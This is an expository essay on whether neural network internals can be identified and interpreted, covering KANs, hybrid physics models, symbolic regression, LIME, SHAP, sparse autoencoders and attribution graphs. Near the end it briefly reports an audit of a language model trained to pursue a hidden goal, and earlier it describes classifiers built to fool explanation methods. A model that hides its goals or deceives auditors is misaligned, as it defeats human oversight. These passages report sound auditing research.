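MLPs have ambiguities too, and mathematicians have studied them for longer. In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) ask which networks compute a given function when the nonlinear function at each unit is known. The S-shaped function tanh satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit doesn't change the network's output. Reordering the units of a layer doesn't change it either. Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that for tanh and a class of similar functions, symmetries of the nonlinear function account for all the networks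 that compute the same function.

Other nonlinear functions leave more freedom. A clipped ReLU, ρ, returns its input between 0 and 1, zero below that range and one above it. It satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1).

At t = 0.7, for example, the right side is 0.5 + 0.2. One unit can therefore be split into two, one of those can be split again, and so on without end. The ordinary ReLU allows rescaling by any positive number. In the four-unit network for 3a − 2b, the first unit could have weights of 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0.5, with its output weight reduced from 4 to 2.

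A tanh network without redundant units has nearly unique weights, but hardly anyone can read them. A KAN's curves are readable but much less constrained, because a learned outer curve can compensate for changes that a fixed tanh cannot. A scientific reading needs a model to be both readable and identifiable, and neither property guarantees the other.

These theorems also assume that one knows the function's output for every input. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that knowing it only for a finite set of training examples can only increase the range of networks that fit.

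### A constant that a neural network can absorb

Hybrid models, also called universal differential equations, combine a known equation with a neural network that represents the unknown part. For a mass on a spring, such a model might be x'' = −kx + N(x), where x'' is the acceleration, k is the stiffness per unit of mass, and N is a neural network that should learn whatever the linear law misses. For any number c,

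−kx + N(x) = −(k + c)x + (N(x) + cx).

Suppose the true law is x'' = −4x − 0.5x³, and the model has the form x'' = −kx + N(x). Training could return k = 4 and N(x) = −0.5x³, or k = 1 and N(x) = −3x − 0.5x³. Both give the same acceleration at every x, such as −4.5 at x = 1. The learned k may then depend on where training started, and a physicist who reported it as a measured stiffness would be wrong. *PH-KAN* ran into a similar problem when it learned an energy function and the matrices that multiply it at the same time.

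Researchers can make k meaningful again by constraining N, but its value depends on the constraint:

| Constraint on N | Positions in the data | Resulting k |
|---|---|---|
| Zero slope at x = 0 | Any range that includes 0 | 4 |
| Smallest possible mean square | Evenly spread from −1 to 1 | 4.3 |
| Smallest possible mean square | Evenly spread from −2 to 2 | 5.2 |

*Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, a 2021 paper by Yuan Yin and colleagues, keeps the neural part small and shows that this gives a unique split under suitable conditions. In the spring example, however, the linear term then absorbs as much of the cubic force as a straight line can, so k grows with the range of the data. Purified curves in additive models depend on the population in the same way. If theory implies that the unknown force depends only on velocity, it is better to give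 N the velocity but not the position. Observations at two different positions with the same velocity are then enough to determine k.

Experiments with physics-informed networks show how well training can recover constants when nothing can absorb them. Such a network represents the solution of an equation, and training penalises it for violating that equation. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, applied the method to a modified Van der Pol oscillator,

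x' = ay, y' = μ(1 − x^2.15)y − cx,

with true values a = 1, μ = 0.01 and c = 1. They supplied the form of the equations and left the three constants unknown. From 100 measurements over 20 units of time, training gave a = 1.0000, μ = 0.0099 and c = 0.9998. Over 50 units of time, μ came out about 7% too low, while a and c stayed within 0.1% of their true values. In a reaction–diffusion equation with a true reaction coefficient of 0.7, they obtained 0.6994 and 0.6985 on two different domains.

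The network in these experiments could change the trajectory but could not add a term to the equation. Adding an unconstrained N(x) to the second Van der Pol equation would have made c as arbitrary as k is in the spring model. The accuracy of the recovered constants therefore depends on the researchers already knowing the full form of the law.

### How much do the formulas vary between runs?

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that other scientists will find it hard to reproduce or trust an explanation if a change of random seed gives a different formula for the same data. They trace much of the instability to the usual way of assigning formulas to a KAN's curves, which matches each curve separately to a function from a list. When the software can shift and stretch these functions, several may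 fit the same curve almost equally well. A small mismatch in one curve can also become a large error as later curves transform it.

Their alternative tests each candidate inside the whole network. The software takes the most important curve that has no name yet, replaces it with a candidate function, retrains the network briefly and records the error. It then restores the network and tries the next candidate. After trying them all, it keeps the candidate with the lowest error and moves on to the next curve.

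Sovrano and colleagues compared the methods on ten equations from a benchmark based on Feynman's physics lectures, using 25 candidate functions. They varied the network's width, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the number of pruning rounds. The table gives the median test error across these settings. The largest improvement came on equation I.12.1, the friction law, in which force is the product of two inputs.

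| Curves during training | Functions chosen one curve at a time | Functions chosen by effect on the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Splines | 9.49 | 0.0331 |
| Radial bases (sums of bell-shaped bumps) | 1.03 | 0.0212 |

Two changes produced the headline reduction of 99.8%, from 9.49 to 0.0212, but the new selection method accounts for nearly all of it. Separate matching did badly on a plain product even though the networks included multiplication nodes. Sovrano and colleagues tested three random seeds separately, at one fixed setting. With splines, separate matching had a mean error of 107 on the friction law (standard deviation 143), compared with 0.072 for selection in context (standard deviation 0.023).

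Selection in context gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. Matching radial-basis curves separately did best on the other three, though on one of these the differences were not statistically significant. Testing candidates in context takes more computation, and Sovrano and colleagues did not give the methods equal amounts of it.

All these figures measure prediction error, which can stay stable while the formulas change. A method that returned exp(log x + log y) on one run and the sum-and-difference form on the next would score perfectly both times. Sovrano and colleagues inspected the recovered formulas for consistency but left measuring their agreement numerically to future work. They note that this would first require a rule for deciding when two expressions count as the same.

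### Curves that match short formulas

*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) defines symbolic fidelity, which measures how many of the curves in a single network resemble formulas, rather than comparing formulas between runs. It is the share of the network's active curves that a short expression can match within a set tolerance, over the values that actually reach each curve. The expression can use only functions from a stated list and at most a stated number of terms. Under the paper's strict tolerance, it must account for at least 99.99% of the curve's variation.

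Their clearest example is y = sin(x)/x, fitted by a KAN with a multiplication node. A standard KAN predicted the function accurately, but none of its active curves matched a short expression, so its symbolic fidelity was 0%. Their own method found sin x and 1/x and scored 100%. The standard network's behaviour is easy to explain, because for any function h that is never zero,

sin(x)/x = [h(x) sin x] × [1/(x h(x))].

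Multiplication nodes make products easier to recognise, but when both factors depend on the same input, they allow infinitely many factorisations. Multiplying one factor by a nonzero function h(x) and dividing the other by it leaves the product unchanged. With h(x) = eˣ, for instance, one curve is a wave that grows exponentially and the other includes a matching decay. Nothing in ordinary training favours the textbook factorisation.

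Bagrow and Bongard's method, S2KAN, builds each curve from named functions, such as x, sin x and 1/x, together with polynomial and wave terms and a spline. Every term has a gate that training can close. The training objective is roughly

½ log(mean squared error) + k log(n)/(2n),

where n is the number of training examples and k is the number of parameters behind open gates. With 800 examples, an extra named function has to cut the mean squared error by about 0.8% to justify its cost. A spline counts as 15 parameters and has to cut it by about 12%. The network can therefore keep a spline where the named functions fail, but only if the gain is large.

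On four real datasets, S2KAN had higher median symbolic fidelity than a standard KAN under every combination of tolerance and length that Bagrow and Bongard tried. The difference was greatest for concrete strength data. With the strict tolerance and only one term allowed, 77.8% of S2KAN's active curves qualified, compared with none in the typical standard KAN. S2KAN also kept only 61 curves, compared with 448. But its clearer curves sometimes came with lower accuracy. S2KAN accounted for 89.4% of the variation in concrete strength, compared with 91.5% for the standard KAN. Across 30 combinations of benchmark formula and network shape, S2KAN met a strict accuracy threshold in 23 cases and the standard KAN in 29.

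Bagrow and Bongard caution that the score depends on the list of allowed functions, which can favour S2KAN because some of those functions are also its building blocks. They also note that it measures each curve separately, and simple curves can still combine into an unwieldy formula. Nor does a high score show that a network has only one readable form, because both multiplication networks at the start of this section would score 100%.

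A named function can also be misleading. In one S2KAN for concrete, the most important branch represented the effect of age as a linear function of the logarithm of age plus two wave terms. The strength it predicted kept rising from day 3 to day 365, but more and more slowly. Bagrow and Bongard warn that the wave terms do not imply a periodic effect of age. Over this range, the wave terms only bend the line into the right shape, and other functions could have done the same.

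Recovery can also depend on the random seed. When Bagrow and Bongard removed 1/x from S2KAN's list and retrained the model on sin(x)/x, a spline learned the missing 1/x almost exactly in three of five runs, while the splines in a standard KAN never did.

### Choosing functions during training

The method of Faroughi and colleagues also selects functions during training, but more strictly. Each unit of a Symbolic-KAN computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a function from a list to it. The unit starts with a mixture of candidate functions, and training gradually narrows the mixture to one, so nobody has to match a learned curve to a formula afterwards.

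Their reaction–diffusion experiments show how much the selected functions can change with the interval. The true solution was sin³(6x), and the list contained sine, cosine, the exponential, x and x². On the interval from −2 to 2, the six units of the first layer used one cosine, two exponentials and three squares. On the interval from −4 to 4, they used three sines, one cosine and two linear functions. Across all 24 units, the number of sines and cosines rose from 13 to 21. Both networks were accurate, with errors of about 0.06% and 0.9%.

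Faroughi and colleagues conclude that the larger domain reveals more of the solution's structure and that the method progressively uncovers the correct form. The rise in sines and cosines fits this account. But on the shorter interval the two networks compute almost the same function from quite different parts, so the parts are not identifiable there. A much simpler exact form was also available from the same list:

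sin³(6x) = ¾ sin(6x) − ¼ sin(18x).

Two sines would have been enough, but the trained networks passed their inputs through four layers of six functions. The researchers had turned off the removal of unneeded units for this experiment. The selected functions suggest that the solution oscillates, but nobody could read the solution itself from them.

Some lists of functions differ only in naming, since a cosine is a shifted sine. Howard, Brunton and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SINDy-KANs*, whose method fits each curve of a KAN with a sparse sum of library terms while the network trains, much as SINDy fits a whole equation. On data from cos(x² + y), the network first learned sin(x² + y + π/2), which is the same function. After further training it reached cos(x² + y), and the penalty on the size of the coefficients fell from a value proportional to 3 + π/2, or about 4.6, to one proportional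 to 3. The standard KAN software returned a formula without the x² term.

A sparsity penalty can thus select one member of a family of equivalent formulas. This makes results easier to compare, but the choice reflects the penalty, not the data. If the library had contained the sine but not the cosine, training would have stopped at the first form.

The damped pendulum in Howard and colleagues shows two terms sharing one effect. The true acceleration is −9.81 sin x − 0.05y, where y is the angular velocity. A network with one hidden layer returned

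−9.7877 sin x − 0.0499y − 0.0185x.

The last term looks like a weak spring but actually accounts for a little of the effect of gravity, just as N can account for part of k. For small angles, sin x is nearly equal to x, and the two coefficients add up to 9.806, almost exactly the true value. A network with two hidden layers returned −9.7975 sin x − 0.0499y, without the extra term. On noiseless data from the Lorenz equations, a network with multiplication nodes recovered all the terms and their coefficients to at least four decimal places. Howard and colleagues note that the method still needs derivatives of the measurements, so noise remains a concern, and that the right number of layers is hard to know in advance.

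Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, let training choose the number of layers as well. They start with a network that is too large and penalise the total number of parts it keeps. Removing connections alone did not produce compact and accurate networks, but combining it with choosing the depth did. As with the other penalties, the result is the shortest description that training found, and an equally short one may exist.

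### Many models with nearly equal accuracy

Real data rarely determine the function itself, let alone its parameters. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In his example, a linear regression uses five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of them usually give an error within 1% of the lowest. A Rashomon set consists of all the models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best.

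Bagrow and Bongard's models of concrete strength show how much such models can differ on a scientific question. The typical test error was 4.90 megapascals for the standard KAN and 5.27 for S2KAN. Concrete normally gains strength as it cures, but when the researchers varied the age of each recipe and held its ingredients fixed, the standard KAN predicted that 63.5% of recipes would lose more than one megapascal at some point, compared with 8.8% for S2KAN. Test error alone would not have revealed that the slightly more accurate model was much less plausible about ageing.

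Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr argue in the 2022 paper *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that a large Rashomon set is likely to include simple models. If so, a researcher who insists on a readable model may lose little or no accuracy. But a large set also weakens any conclusion the researcher draws from reading one model, because many others fit about as well.

A more cautious approach is to report what holds across the whole set of good models. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici do this for the importance of inputs in the 2019 paper *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They look for an input's lowest and highest importance across the set. If the lowest value is well above zero, every good model of that type relies on the input. If it is zero, some good model does without the input, so a large coefficient in another model proves little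 about the input's importance.

### The view that only the function matters

In *NestyNet. II. Coherent Function-Space Posteriors from Scientific Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) fit neural networks to astronomical data and reject reading individual parameters. They write, "The parameters are scaffolding." They argue that uncertainty should describe the fitted function, because the data constrain that function and scientists use it.

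In the two-parameter model y = abx, different values of a and b can fit the data equally well. If y rises by 6 for each unit of x, a could be 2 and b 3, or a could be 60 and b 0.1. An error bar on a therefore has no useful meaning, but the product ab can have a small, well-defined one.

Ibata and colleagues calculate how the whole fitted curve would shift if each measurement changed slightly within its error. They then find the few patterns of change that account for most of these shifts. They fitted a network with 800 parameters to a simulated disk of stars, and four patterns captured 99% of the uncertainty in the vertical gravitational force. They combined the patterns at random to produce 4,000 plausible versions of the function, then calculated forces and densities from all of them in 0.8 seconds. Rewriting the network in other parameters would not change the calculated uncertainty, as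 long as the data and prior assumptions constrain every parameter.

This uncertainty covers only small changes around one solution, with the architecture and several other choices held fixed. Training from a different starting point could reach another solution, so the method does not explore the whole Rashomon set.

The function-space view also helps with the spring model. The split between k and N is arbitrary, but the slope of the total acceleration at x = 0 is −4 in every version. A physicist can define stiffness by that slope and calculate it from the trained model, whatever the value of k. In both multiplication networks, doubling x doubles the output. Such statements hold for any network that computes the function, and one can check them without reading the parameters.

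However, not all internal structure is scaffolding. Where the single-unit theorem applies, the function determines the inner curves up to scale and shift, so they are as much a fact about the function as its slope is. For example, a physicist could make accurate predictions from a table of combined velocities without ever thinking of rapidity. The inner curve of a one-unit KAN would show rapidity, and any other single unit that meets the theorem's conditions would show the same curve up to scale and shift.

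## How far can post-hoc explanations of trained networks be trusted?

For positive x and y, the networks exp(log x + log y) and ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 both compute xy, but they are built from different curves. Any method that uses only inputs and outputs will describe them identically. Defenders of post-hoc explanation count this as an advantage. Many questions are only about the function, such as whether a bank's model would approve a loan if the applicant earned more, and an analyst can answer them by running the model. The designer can then choose whichever architecture predicts best. Other post-hoc methods examine a network's internal steps, and an analyst can test their explanations by switching off the part that supposedly matters and checking whether the output changes as expected.

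### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time by fitting a linear model to a classifier's behaviour near that input. For a text, the steps are:

1. List the words in the text and treat each as present or absent.
2. Make a few thousand variants of the text by deleting words at random.
3. Run the classifier on every variant.
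4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original text.
5. Fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs, using only a handful of the words, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the classifier, L is the squared error between f and g with each variant weighted by its closeness π, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, in this case a limit on the number of words.

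In the best-known example, a classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy score did not reveal this. With LIME, an analyst could find the problem without a readable model, much as doctors could find the asthma effect by reading the additive model for pneumonia.

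An invented example shows how much LIME depends on its settings. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to any message that contains "Posting" or "Host" and 0.1 to all others, and an analyst applies LIME to a message with both words.

| Words kept | Classifier's output | Linear fit, all variants weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Either one | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |

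The fit is 0.3 plus 0.4 for each word present, so it gives the original message an impossible probability of 1.1. If each deletion cuts a variant's weight tenfold, the score for each word falls from 0.4 to 0.07, because deleting only one of them doesn't change the probability. Both fits are correct least-squares solutions, but they give different weight to the variant without either word. Gambhir and colleagues warn that this weighting and the method of generating variants can significantly affect the explanation.

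Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear model may not be faithful if the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the variants, which would have shown the poor fit in the table.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP to remove some of this freedom. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing a model's inputs one at a time. Each new input changes the expected output and gets credit for the change. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders:

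φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here φᵢ is the score of input i, n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the expected output given only the inputs in S.

For the message with two telltale words, let v(S) be the classifier's output when only the words in S remain. "Posting" raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its score is the average of 0.8 and 0, or 0.4. "Host" gets the same score. The baseline of 0.1 and the two scores add up to 0.9, the classifier's output for the full message. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy it along with two other properties: a missing input gets no credit, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes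 more. They also derive the weights that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values.

For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the coefficient. The scores depend only on the function, so the four-unit network for 3a − 2b gets the same scores as the linear model. If a and b are independent and each average zero, the scores at a = 1 and b = 1 are 3 and −2. SHAP recovers the two coefficients, which do not appear among the network's twelve weights.

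The sum runs over every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

### Credit for an input the model ignores

The proof of uniqueness assumes a given v, but "the expected output for someone who knows only these inputs" can be defined in more than one way. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, showed the difference with a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal in the data. The output to be explained here is the one for x₁ = x₂ = 1.

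Conditional Shapley values average over the cases that match the known inputs. If x₂ is known to be 1, x₁ must be 1 too, so the expected output is 1. Interventional values fix the known inputs and draw the others from their usual distribution, independently of the known ones. Fixing x₂ at 1 leaves the expected output at 0.5.

| Known inputs | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
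| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Score of x₂** | 0.25 | 0 |

The score of x₂ is the average of v(x₂) − v(none) and v(both) − v(x₁). With conditional values this is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, so x₁ and x₂ get equal credit. With interventional values it is zero, so x₁ gets all the credit.

An interventional score measures how the output responds when someone changes the number fed into the program, while a conditional score measures how much a forecast of the output would change once the input's value was known. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". The interventional version suits an engineer who wants to know what the program uses, and the conditional version suits an investigator who suspects that a model treats groups differently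 through inputs that stand in for group membership.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but estimated them by assuming independent inputs, which produces interventional values instead. Janzing and colleagues argue that this estimate was conceptually right and that attempts to "improve" it were a mistake. Their critics point out that interventional values require running the model on cases that never occur, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. A trained network's output for such a case may be an accident of training. Conditional values avoid such cases, but as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes, they require an additional model of how the inputs depend on one another.

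A model that uses only x₁ and a model that outputs x₂ alone would make the same prediction for every case in the data. Conditional values are identical for the two models. Interventional values give all the credit to x₁ in the first and to x₂ in the second, but they can distinguish the models only by using impossible inputs.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018) made the most influential case against post-hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*: "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that matched a black box on every input would equal the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any explanation of a model that is still a black box must therefore differ from it on some inputs, and users generally don't know which. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a judge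 or doctor may be relying on it in one of those cases.

Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still be wrong about which inputs the model uses. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS may depend on race only through them. ProPublica had adjusted for both, but a linear adjustment can fail if COMPAS is nonlinear.

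Rudin recommends readable models instead. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, she found that different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results and correct the data helped much more.

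Rudin's central argument is valid for an explanation meant to replace the whole model, but most explanations cover less. "Raising a by one raises the output by 3" is true of the four-unit network at every input, although it leaves out the hidden units. An exactly computed Shapley value is a true statement about a particular average, but a reader who takes it for something else will be mistaken. Rudin partly accepts this, since she suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Her practical concern remains, because users still have to know what a summary covers.

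*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares post-hoc explanations to the idealised models of science, which simplify their subject but still help researchers understand it. Oh says researchers must test such explanations and state their limits. Oh also cites proofs from complexity theory that finding an explanation that is both interpretable and fully faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models.

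The benefit of post-hoc explanations depends on the task and the people using them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends them by citing their effects in use. In one study it cites, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI system came with maps of the image regions it had relied on. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. But the paper also describes studies in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine, and another in which empty explanations inspired about as much trust as genuine ones.

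The other main reply is that for some tasks, no known readable model is as accurate as a black box. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data whose columns have a natural meaning. She accepts that some applications may need a black box, although she had not found such an application in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. For general language tasks, no model with readable parameters matches the best ordinary networks, so the only explanations available to people who use those networks are post-hoc.

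### Failures of the early methods

Saliency maps colour each pixel of an image according to how strongly it affects a classifier's output, usually by calculating the output's gradient with respect to that pixel. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers compared a trained network's maps with those of an untrained network with random weights, and with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which could not learn any real connection between picture and label. A method that explains the network should give clearly different maps in each comparison. The maps from some methods, including Guided Backprop, hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any classifier.

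In a related example from Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for one photograph of a dog. Both maps show which pixels the network uses, but not what it does with them.

Someone can also deliberately design a model so that its explanations mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but showed no such bias on the artificial variants that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations looked harmless. The attack exploits the impossible inputs at the centre of the dispute over Shapley values. An auditor who looked only at the classifiers' decisions about real people could still have found the bias.

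Different methods also often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In the 2022 paper *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, and whether an input raised or lowered the output. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts, and many resolved them with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best. Some disagreements are harmless because the methods measure different things, as the two kinds of Shapley value do. Others come from arbitrary settings, such as LIME's weights.

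Oh singles out a 2024 proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. For example, if a model f has one input x, its SHAP score is f(x) minus the average of f. Two models with the same output at x = 1 and the same average get the same score there, even if one is rising and the other is falling. A positive score therefore doesn't tell a user whether raising x would raise the output. Changing x slightly and rerunning the model would answer that directly, as Astra's experiments on small networks did.

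Users of newer versions of SHAP still have to choose which question they want answered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a variant that calculates interventional values but allows only realistic combinations of inputs. In the x₁/x₂ example, x₂ = 1 can occur only with x₁ = 1, so this variant gives the conditional answer again, with half the credit going to the ignored input.

### Fitting formulas to the parts of a network

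Symbolic distillation can give a more complete explanation. A researcher trains a neural network on the data and then uses symbolic regression to find a formula that reproduces the network's output. For a large problem, this works only if the network has parts that are simple enough to describe one at a time.

Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict how particles move in the 2020 paper *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. The graph network treats each particle as a node. One small network takes a pair of particles as input and produces a "message", a short list of numbers. The messages that reach each particle are added up, and another small network turns the sum into an acceleration. Training penalised large messages, so only a few of the numbers carried information. After training, those few numbers closely matched linear combinations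 of the true force components, and the researchers used symbolic regression to recover the force laws from them.

Dividing the problem into parts makes the search for a formula manageable. In a system of 30 bodies, each body's acceleration depends on 29 relative positions with three coordinates each, and searching for a formula in 87 variables is hopeless. But the force between two bodies depends only on their relative position and a few properties such as mass.

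However, the messages are not identifiable. If the true force has components Fₓ and F_y, the network can send Fₓ + F_y and Fₓ − F_y instead, and the next part of the network can recover Fₓ as half their sum. A KAN can similarly stretch its internal quantities, but this network can mix several of them. A researcher who expects a separate formula for each component has to allow for such mixtures.

Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to simulations of dark matter and found a new formula that predicts its concentration from the surrounding structures. The formula predicted cases unlike the training data more accurately than the network it was extracted from, so the explanation was more useful because it did not copy the network perfectly. Rudin treats every difference between an explanation and its model as an error in the explanation, but when the goal is to learn about the world,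 the error may be in the model.

Pablo Lemos and colleagues used the same approach in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They trained a graph network on 30 years of data on the motion of the sun, planets and large moons, and symbolic regression on the learned force gave Newton's law of gravitation. They also inferred the bodies' masses instead of supplying them. Orbits alone fix only the product of each mass and G, since doubling every mass and halving G leaves the accelerations unchanged.

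This success depended on many built-in assumptions. Lemos and colleagues built in that the law is the same in every place and direction, that force equals mass times acceleration, and that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They also structured the network so that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up. These assumptions left open how the force depends on distance and mass, which was Newton's great discovery but only one part of his theory. Much of the readability therefore came from the architecture, as it does in a KAN, although the formula came from analysis after training.

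The researchers could recognise the result because physicists already knew the law. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it are never enough to establish how a phenomenon works. Neither accuracy nor faithfulness tests whether the model reaches its predictions by the same process that produces the outcomes in nature. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses, which then need support from theory or experiment.

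### Sparse autoencoders

Language models do not divide neatly into parts as a graph network does, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions in the plane are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the projection onto its own direction is 1 and the projection onto each of the others is −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so later units can respond to each feature separately even though neither neuron represents a single feature.

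A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions. It takes the list of activations h at some point in the network and approximates it as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m,

where the directions d are the same for every input and the amounts a vary. The number of directions, m, is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training rewards an accurate approximation and keeps most of the amounts at zero for any one input. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

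Sparse autoencoders have proved useful in practice. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then gave it to four teams to audit. Three teams uncovered the goal, using sparse autoencoders along with conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which had only limited access to the model, failed.

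Other tests have been less favourable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the idea behind the saliency checks and found that standard automated interpretability scores were similar for trained networks and networks with random weights. A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the network has learned. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starts. Two runs with 131,000 directions had only about 30% of their features in common, so the list of features, like the curves of many KANs, is not identifiable.

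*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem, feature splitting. A larger autoencoder may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, and in the extreme case it could store a separate feature for every training example. The approximation also loses information. In a test the paper cites, an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations of one GPT-4 layer, and the modified model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after about 10% of its training computation.

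### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how a model gets from one to another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs for this purpose in *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They train transcoders to replace the model's MLP layers. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output instead of reproducing its activations. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and keep only the strongest connections.

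When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the attribution graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". To test this path, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using an intermediate step that an explanation based only on inputs and outputs could not have revealed.

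The researchers also reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs treat as fixed which earlier words the model attends to, so they cannot explain why it attends to them. They also contain error nodes, which stand for what the transcoders fail to reproduce.

Bushnaq and colleagues object that an attribution graph doesn't describe the model's computation, because nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The graph shows how strongly one feature influenced another on one prompt, but not the rule that connects them. Attributions based on gradients can also be badly wrong. Suppose the model divides its attention between two words, and a feature gives one of them a score advantage of 10. That word then receives 99.995% of the attention. Multiplying the gradient by 10 gives an estimated influence of about 0.05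 percentage points, but removing the feature would cut the word's share to 50%, a change about a thousand times larger.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition belongs partly to both camps. Like readable models, it explains a network through its weights, but it does so after training and needs a second round of optimisation. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts,

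W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

each of which responds to one pattern v in its input and writes one pattern u to its output.

The hidden layer of the four-unit network shows that requiring the parts to sum to the original matrix does not determine how to split it. The matrix has the rows (1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5), (1, 4) and (−1, −4). One split has a part that reads a + 0.5b and writes to h₁ and h₂, and another that reads a + 4b and writes to h₃ and h₄. A second split has one part that reads a and another that reads b, both writing to all four units. Both splits sum to the same matrix, so the choice depends on which parts the network does not need on particular inputs. If b is zero in most of the data, the split into a and b is better, because the network usually does not need the part that reads b. As with purified curves in additive models, the result depends on the data as well as the function.

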